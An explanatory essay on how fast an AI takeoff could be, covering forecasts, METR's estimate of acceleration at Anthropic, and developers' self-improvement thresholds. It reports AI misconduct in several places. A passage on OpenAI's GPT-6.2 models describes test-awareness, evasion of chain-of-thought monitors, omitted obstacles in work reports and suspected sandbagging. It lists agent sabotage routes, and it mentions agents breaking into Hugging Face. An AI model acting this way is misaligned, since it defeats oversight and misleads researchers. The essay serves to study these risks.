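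A fairly weak loop could explain METR's central guesses. If a fifth of the extra speed had other causes, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. A loop at 40 percent of the strength needed to sustain itself could eventually do as much. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration put the loop at about 60 percent of that strength, enough to eventually multiply the pace by 2.5, so METR's finding is consistent with their view that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. It doesn't confirm that view, because a loop above the threshold would also have doubled the pace before increasing it further.

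Claim C3 (years of progress in months) is also some way from being met. Under the test set out earlier, it requires three years of gains within six months, six times the old pace, and in areas well beyond programming. Anthropic has perhaps reached a third of that pace, on tasks that are easy to grade.

Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He may be right, but METR's estimate is not enough to support that conclusion. It compares the pace of progress in one year with the pace before it, which can't show how the pace itself is changing over time. A second year at twice the old pace would favour the row for 0.5, and a rise to three or four times the old pace would favour the rows below it. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and lists this as one reason its estimate might be too low.

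## If AI research were fully automated, how sharp would the takeoff be?

Even if the naive extrapolation is right and AI can do all AI research by late 2027, we would still know little about how fast progress would be afterwards. The date and the speed are separate questions, although forecasters often revise both at once. Claim C3 (years of progress in months) depends mostly on the speed. Published estimates of it mostly range from a few months to several years, and they rest more on a handful of guesses than on data.

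### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They define a year of progress as what better algorithms and more chips have recently achieved together in a year, so software improvements alone would have to match the gains from both.

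Their simulation drew three inputs at random. The return to research, r, ranged from 0.4 to 3.6. The initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once AI does all the research, ranged from 2 to 32 times. The remaining room for efficiency improvements ranged from 6 to 16 factors of ten.

A simplified calculation shows how much the first two matter. Suppose chips and algorithms together normally produce a tenfold gain a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. Suppose also that efficiency normally triples every year and that λ is 1 in the growth equation. The table gives the time those ten doublings would take.

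| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | almost 8 years | 2 years | 9.5 months |
| 8 times | almost 2 years | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 32 times | 6 months | 45 days | 18 days |

Whether C3 is satisfied depends on the initial speed-up as well as r. An r of 0.8 can satisfy it if the initial speed-up is large enough, and an r of 1.2 can fail to if the speed-up is small. The debate has concentrated on r, although the initial speed-up is at least as hard to estimate. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra chips, AI would have to multiply research labour about 44-fold to produce an eightfold speed-up, and about 550-fold to produce a 32-fold speed-up. A company might have that many AI researchers, but nobody has tested the formula anywhere near those numbers.

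The limit on software matters more for the larger forecast. Ten years of progress would require ten factors of ten in efficiency, so a run with only eight left can't produce it, however fast the loop is. The human brain gives a rough minimum for the efficiency that is possible, because people become experts after seeing far less text than a language model does. The researchers asked various people how much more efficient than a brain a learning system could be. One of the researchers conceded in a reply to readers that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also make early stalls more likely. If only two factors of ten remained, the software would stop improving before delivering three years of progress.

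### Research taste

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from doing all of a company's coding to being superintelligent within 2027. In the model behind this forecast, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes about 70% as long as the one before.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions was about 65 percent of the forecast pace. If the whole scenario slowed to that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is only about a year and a half, so a scenario can be well behind schedule and still describe a sharp takeoff.

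By then the group had also replaced its model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which puts more weight on research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, more coding ability adds little because a shortage of chips limits experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The sharpness of the takeoff then depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

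Under Eli Lifland's central estimates, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of his simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17 percent they shortened at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

The full model also includes growth in chips. It gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would take under three years. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans is at least twice their lead over the typical professional, at virtually every mental task. After considering what the model left out, Lifland raised the two figures to 30 and 60 percent.

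He based his estimate of how fast taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. The comparison is shaky because most of those skills are easier to practise and score than choosing a research project. In August 2026, he raised the estimate after seeing unpublished work from P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to work on open-ended questions did much worse, though they ran on an older model.

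The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), also corrected an omission that had made very fast takeoffs too easy. In the earlier model, AI could benefit from new algorithms before anyone had trained a new system with them. Adding the training time slowed the takeoff somewhat. In his own forecast, Brendan Halstead also gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum takeoff length of six months, to allow for delays that nobody has thought of.

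### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues far more than any other evidence since *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that AI was already speeding up research as much as that scenario had projected for five months later. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. With such a system, a company would do better using AI alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such a system only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

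The revision mainly changes when the takeoff would start. It may also imply a sharper takeoff, because earlier takeoffs tend to be sharper in the December 2025 model. Among simulations in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent had doublings that shortened faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. A feedback loop strong enough to bring the date forward tends to stay strong afterwards. Kokotajlo has doubts about this link and suggests that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, since companies would have far more chips by then.

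The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It also relied on METR's central guesses, which imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate for all developers is a speed-up of 1.4. If AI is credited with 80 percent of that speed-up, as before, it makes their progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which would be a much weaker reason to move a forecast by more than a year.

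Others moved in the same direction but less far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also reports that Christiano, who made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with Christiano's gradual view, which always allowed for fast later stages.

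### Asking other forecasters

Forecasts from people who build takeoff models may reflect who chooses to build them. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a slightly broader group of eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions. They asked whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the training compute that older methods would have needed to match a newer model, so doubling both compute and algorithmic efficiency quadruples it.

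The median answer was 20 percent among the AI experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the AI experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5 percent. When asked instead to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

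The last condition is the closest to full automation, so it is the most informative about C3. Answers to the others depend on timing as well as speed, because someone who expected an explosion in 2031 would have to answer no. A threefold pace is also only half the pace that the earlier test of C3 requires. With eight experts, one or two changed answers could noticeably shift a median, and METR calls some of the combined figures fragile.

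The two groups disagreed even more about what a faster pace would do to the world. The experts gave a median probability above 18 percent to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent. The two groups remained far apart even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such a pace to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, but many of the superforecasters did not, and they also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

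Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking for reasons instead of probabilities. They invited 182 researchers and held the interviews in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of those interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The 14 main questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what evidence would show it, and how people should respond.

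Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned a shortage of compute and five a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One researcher at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement "is not happening today" but will suddenly start working one day, and expected something much more gradual.

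Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff can see unreleased models, but people who already expect automated research are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism, and one said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So where researchers work is a poor guide to who is right. The sample also wasn't random, and people who agree to an hour's interview about automated AI research probably take it more seriously than those who ignore the invitation.

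### Better chips and more factories

Most of these forecasts concern software, but AI could also help to produce more computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better algorithms, designs better chips, or helps to build and run more chip factories. They think the two hardware loops could produce an intelligence explosion even if the software loop never took off or soon levelled off.

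Software is the fastest route to better AI because a new method can spread across existing chips once somebody has tested it and trained a model with it. With a new chip design, companies first have to manufacture enough chips to matter. A new factory takes years to build and needs specialised machines from many suppliers. AI could shorten all these steps, with robots doing some of the physical work, but the first rounds of hardware improvement would still be slow.

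The slower loops can still sustain a software loop that would slow down by itself. If r is 0.8, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls as algorithms improve on a fixed stock of chips. Extra chips can offset this by running more AI researchers. To keep growth steady, the company needs only about 19 percent more chips for every doubling of efficiency. If AI's own work on hardware adds more chips than that, progress accelerates again.

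New hardware also helps in ways this calculation leaves out. It provides compute for experiments and for larger training runs, which matter if many algorithms help only at scale. Better chips would still help after software had reached its limit, since the same algorithms could run on more powerful machines.

Lifland raised his model's estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under three years by 17 percentage points, mainly because the model leaves out AI's work on chips and the wider economy. He raised the chance of one in under a year by only 4 points. Halstead similarly thinks that counting such work would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. These judgments suggest that the hardware routes add a lot of support for an acceleration over several years, but hardly any for one lasting weeks.

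They also make it harder for one small project to get far ahead of everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and an explosion that depended on the whole chip industry to spread power across many.

### Reasons to expect less

Forecasters who expect a slow takeoff have written fewer detailed models of what happens after full automation. Early in 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, relaying the Guardian, reported that many people had moved their forecasts later. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, attributed this to AI's uneven performance and the "enormous inertia" of the real world. Inertia concerns how quickly society changes, so it limits the effects of a takeoff more than its speed inside an AI company. Uneven performance matters more for the self-improvement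 loop, because one missing research skill could hold it up.

Even Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that the benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two. Companies had increased reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and they couldn't keep doing so once it used most of their training compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. None of these slowdowns has visibly happened at Anthropic, but the period Kokotajlo named has more than a year left.

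A slowdown of that kind would weaken any loop that can't sustain itself. For example, if growth in chips and staff fell by half, a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually only make up for the loss, and progress would look steady from outside. Forecasters who expect steady progress may therefore be right about the trend even if AI is doing much of the research.

Earlier forecasts should make people wary of confident predictions of slow progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, put the median date for transformative AI at 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was 2031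 as recently as December 2025.

Some forecasts erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Most of the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* have also run ahead of events, although in August the group estimated that actual progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, up from its February estimate. Its first model of when AI would automate coding contained a bug and did not properly allow for ideas getting harder to find. Correcting how the model treated AI's help with research moved the predicted date by about two years, more than the new evidence of the preceding months had.

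All of these are mistakes about dates. Nobody can yet score a forecast of what follows full automation, so a forecaster whose date for the start was ten years too late could still be right that the rest will take a decade. Kokotajlo said in December that disputes about how to model the takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular number in the model.

### What a takeoff of weeks would need

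None of these forecasts has a takeoff of weeks as its central case. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year. In the December 2025 model, the fastest outcomes the group describes take months, even counting only from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden give no headline figure for a takeoff of weeks, and such a takeoff appears in the simplified table above only where the initial speed-up is 32-fold and r is at the top of its range. Neither survey included a question about takeoffs of weeks.

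To forecast a thousandfold gain in efficiency within four weeks, one would have to assume an enormous boost to research on the first day, enough compute to test all the resulting ideas, and a software limit that is still far away. Training would also have to be fast. If each round of improvement doubles efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds, so each would have to take less than three days. Larger gains per round would mean fewer rounds, but the table's 18-day figure doesn't include any training time.

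The rounds could get much shorter as algorithms improve. After a thousandfold gain, a company could use about thirtyfold of it to cut a three-month training run to three days, and the other thirtyfold to make a better model. Major improvements might therefore arrive every few days late in a takeoff. But the company would first have to make the thousandfold gain with training runs that start out taking months. The sharpest part of the takeoff would then follow months of acceleration visible inside the company, unless most of the gain came from changes that need no new training run, or from a new kind of learning algorithm such as Byrnes imagines.

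## How do AI developers' safety rules test for it?

If a takeoff began with months of acceleration inside a company, the staff would have time to respond, provided they noticed it and had agreed beforehand what to do. The leading developers have written rules for this. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, described a model that improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

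Developers have since turned this general warning into thresholds, levels of capability or speed at which a company must take more precautions. The thresholds are based on the core version of the hypothesis, and none of them assumes a small project or a takeoff within days. A takeoff that fast could be over before a company finished measuring it.

### Three sets of thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold at "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a phrase that Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes from a company filing. 80,000 Hours describes this as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These precautions matter more then because a thief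 would get a research workforce as well as a product, and an AI that does much of the research would have many chances to tamper with its successor.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model is rated High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, with their work in 2024 as the baseline. It is rated Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. OpenAI first applied this version in April 2025, to the models o3 and o4-mini, and neither reached High in any category.

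Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the lower one once its use in AI development has substantially sped up progress compared with the past. It reaches the higher one if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company runs regular tests, with an alert level below each threshold, and has used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR.

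| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | Main evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI makes two years of progress fit into one | Trends in test scores, internal efficiency figures, staff surveys | Stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of AI development |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong engineer | Scores on research and engineering tasks | Security controls that meet the High standard |
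| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold pace for several months | Research ability, or time between generations | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Research-engineering tests and the observed pace | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any team that improves AI | Research-engineering tests | Still stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |

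These thresholds correspond to different parts of the core version. OpenAI's High level is about uplift (C1) and could be reached without any change in the company's overall pace, which Anthropic's threshold does require. The fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level is close to the sixfold pace in the earlier test of C3 (years of progress in months). Google DeepMind's automation level is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, the point at which C2 (self-sustaining acceleration) can first be tested fairly.

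A company could cross Anthropic's threshold and then speed up no further, because a doubled pace of progress is consistent with a feedback loop of almost any strength. The threshold is a planning decision about when the precautions should be ready.

### What the factor of 2 measures

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, not how much staff get done. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes about a 3.5-fold uplift in staff output, so a company could truthfully report a threefold uplift and still be below the threshold.

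The words "attributable to AI" make the threshold harder to apply because, on their own, they can be read in at least three ways. The table shows how much Anthropic would have to speed up from its old pace to meet the threshold under each reading, using METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup.

| Reading | Total speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason | 2.0 |
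| AI's share of the extra speed equals the whole of the old pace | 2.25 |
| Progress is twice as fast as it would now be without AI | about 2.7 |

All three figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October 2026 depends on how one interprets the threshold as well as on the measurement.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was reassured by evidence that appeared after the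 model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

Besides the faults in the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for a possible large acceleration well before full automation. It recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Finer grading matters because a yes-or-no question about whether a model could replace a researcher can't distinguish a 1.2x speed-up from a 1.9x one.

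By August, acceleration was the main issue. The public Risk Report ruled out acceleration by a factor of 2 more firmly than the private version, which had a central estimate just below 2. The two versions differ partly because the threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, and the public version gave one. But an estimate so close to the threshold can't support a plain no, and the public version left out how close it was.

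Commercial secrecy probably played a part too, as it did in the redactions to METR's report. It is a good reason to withhold the methods but a poor one to withhold the estimate, because a competitor couldn't learn how to go faster from "just under 2, and possibly over".

METR, which saw both versions, thought in November that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Based on her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she thinks it "looks like" the company has already crossed the threshold.

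In Anthropic's defence, some of the evidence is newer than the August report. According to the Indian Express, only the first of the three unreleased models that METR included had finished training by the end of July. Still, Anthropic's private estimate was already close to 2 without the last of those models.

Anthropic became less reassuring soon afterwards. A few days before METR published its findings, the company amended its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings because investors can sue over omissions, so this was not a formal finding that Anthropic had reached the threshold. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the impression the public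 report gave less than three months earlier.

The analysis that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised is also meant to cover new safety and security measures and where the company stands against its policy. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that AI was accelerating the company's work but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. The date of crossing the threshold matters more than the gap between 1.9 and 2, because if the July models crossed it, the extra protection against theft should have been ready in July.

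Some sceptics dispute that there was much to disclose. Hyperdimensional reports objections from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Between them, the sceptics complained that METR's public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities. If that spending, rather than AI, explains the acceleration, Anthropic has not met its own definition, however fast its progress. METR's finding on training compute answers part of this objection, but does not cover chips used for experiments.

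### OpenAI's first High rating

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of that family's three models High for self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that Sol, the cheaper model launched with it, does not. Mowshowitz quotes this determination in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a chapter on self-improvement. OpenAI calls Astra the first High-rated model it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

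The assessment used five tests:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks it to write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does.
- NanoGPT asks it to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an existing model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
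- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to build models from competition data, and ranks their predictions on examples it has not seen.

The first two are an initial stage and the other three a second stage. Mowshowitz calls the gain on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He thinks the tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model.

That combination is needed because all five tests measure things with a checkable result, while the threshold is about how much the model helps every researcher in the company. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were already running about three days of agent work for each day of their own, which might suggest that everyone had an assistant by then. Whether the assistant was as good as a strong mid-career engineer is a judgement about quality that test scores can't settle.

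An overall capability score can miss differences in the skills that matter most for the self-improvement loop. Mowshowitz notes that Astra and Sol had very similar scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although several other tests clearly separated them and only Astra reached High.

OpenAI considered how a research agent at this level might do harm. The agent could alter test results, produce bad training data, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, but if they passed human review, they could make later models less safe. The agent might also obtain passwords or a model's parameters and run without permission.

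In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing. The next day it described its general approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. It is hard to know how much of this the rating caused. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already strengthening its security, testing and monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

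Some of OpenAI's findings make these safeguards less reassuring. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Both new models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, and OpenAI had listed misleading reports to researchers as one of the dangers. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but he doubts that the safeguards would be enough if it mattered most.

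### Would the thresholds give enough warning?

Surveys are the weakest evidence for any of these thresholds, as METR's criticism and the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's Slack polls both suggest. OpenAI has tried to supplement opinions with records of what its researchers do. At list prices, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth a little over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 in October, and at $23,000 for the researcher at the 90th percentile. These numbers are harder to exaggerate than a feeling of productivity, and they should rise before any effect on finished models appears. But they measure how much researchers use AI, which can be high even when progress is slow.

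Trends in test scores are closer to what Anthropic's threshold covers, but they are slow to show a change. Before the acceleration, Anthropic's scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. If the pace doubled overnight, the extra gain would take about five months to reach 5.8 points, the amount by which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded the old trend. Until then, a real acceleration would be hard to tell from one unusually good model. By the end of those five months, the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in ten. The actual delay was longer, since the trend seems to have steepened in October 2025 and METR published its assessment thirteen months later.

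The speed criterion in OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem, but it is more serious there because the fivefold pace has to last for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made fifteen months' worth of progress before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's answer is its alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, which testers could in principle recognise as soon as the model existed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no way to recognise one. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to define what else a model must do to qualify. Anthropic sets its threshold low enough that reaching it serves as the early warning. That's sensible if there would be a long period of slower acceleration between a factor of 2 and anything dangerous,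 but nobody knows whether there would be.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to base shared capability limits mainly on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, so this test would work earlier than one that requires waiting months for a trend.

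By itself, though, it would be a poor test of self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the recent gain in research ability comes from such reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

The most basic objection is that the developer collects the evidence, interprets it and then decides whether its own rules apply. *OpenAI's red line* points out that in the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had several. Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card again names outside testers for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

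Results can depend on who runs the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. This is only a guess, but if he is right, a threshold based on test scores could fail just when a model reached the capability it was meant to detect.

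Both companies say they are giving outsiders access. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access, and McCandlish argues that the more reviewers can see, the better they can draw attention to situations like this one. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing the results.

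This is a real improvement on a company assessing itself. But OpenAI says these assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor could approve all three without checking whether a model had crossed the self-improvement threshold or how fast research was going. Anthropic's redactions also show that even when assessors have access, others may not learn what they found. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Pachocki thinks the voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory standards with outside auditors.

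Even a correct verdict is useful only if it leads to a definite response. *OpenAI's red line* argues that the framework never defines adequate safeguards for the Critical level, so OpenAI would have to decide what was enough after reaching that level, under pressure to continue. Cybersecurity is a partial precedent: OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in that category and released them with restrictions, so a Critical rating does not necessarily stop a launch. However, restricting what customers can ask would do little about self-improvement, because the main user of an automated AI researcher is the company that built it.

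Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that humans must keep real control over how AI develops its successors. He considers losing that control a fairly narrow risk, and fears that people will come to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although researchers have used it that way for years. Anthropic's threshold is open to this criticism because a company whose staff check every step could cross it, while a slower company that left everything to its agents might not.

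But faster development is a risk even when people stay in charge, because it leaves them less time to check each model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and needs two months to test it properly. If the pace doubles and testing does not get faster, the next model is ready just as the tests end. At any faster pace, the company has to start using new models before it has finished testing the old ones, test each model less thoroughly, or wait.

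## What do the strong and core claims imply for safety strategy and policy?

Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures. Aircraft designers learn from crashes, and AI developers have learned from models that cheated on tests or helped criminals. If the strong version of the foom hypothesis is true, this method will stop working without warning. If only the core version is true, it may still work, but people will have much less time to use it.

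### Planning for no warning

If takeoff lasts days and comes without warning (S1 and S4), the first AI able to overpower its developers could do so before they had learned anything from it. They would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend, before building such a system, or not build it at all. Yudkowsky spent years working on alignment, concluded that nobody would solve it in time, and now argues for an international ban. Rules that take effect once AI research speeds up by a set factor would not help, because the speed-up and the disaster could come in the same week.

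Whether a ban could work depends largely on S3 (little compute). If one gaming graphics card can train a human-level AI, as Byrnes guesses, governments would have to police home computers and perhaps the publication of ideas. Academics work on such ideas openly. The online magazine Foom reported that the organisers of a workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading AI conference expected more than 500 people and said little about safety in their proposal. But if the first such AI needs a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, inspectors can find the data centre. The evidence against S3 therefore makes the strong version less likely and a ban more practical.

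The closest thing to this plan in American politics is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. People can support the bill without expecting a takeoff in days. Its sponsors introduced it after several incidents in which models broke through their developers' safeguards, which is more warning than a believer in S4 would have expected.

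### Planning for a short warning

Under the core claim, developers can still learn from weaker models, and the acceleration gives some warning. They would then need ways to detect the acceleration early and slow it down. They would also need AI to do safety research during the acceleration, because human researchers alone could not keep up with AI that makes years of progress in months.

The plan fails if capability research speeds up too much relative to safety research. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous models are 24 months away and the safety work they require takes 12 months.

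| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Dangerous models arrive after | Safety work is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.4 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10 times, except for two months' work that can't go faster | 2.4 months | 3 months |

Even when AI helps both kinds of research equally, the company can be late with safety work because some of it takes a fixed amount of time. Staff may need to watch how people use a model, or a parliament may need to pass a law. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. They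 are less worried about cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of software.

Safety research may also be harder to automate. Anthropic's agents did very well on a safety problem when people supplied the scoring rule, but nobody has a rule for scoring whether a model smarter than its evaluators is honest. A misaligned AI doing the research might also sabotage it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* raises the possibility that the burst will come just as dangerous new capabilities emerge and earlier alignment methods stop working.

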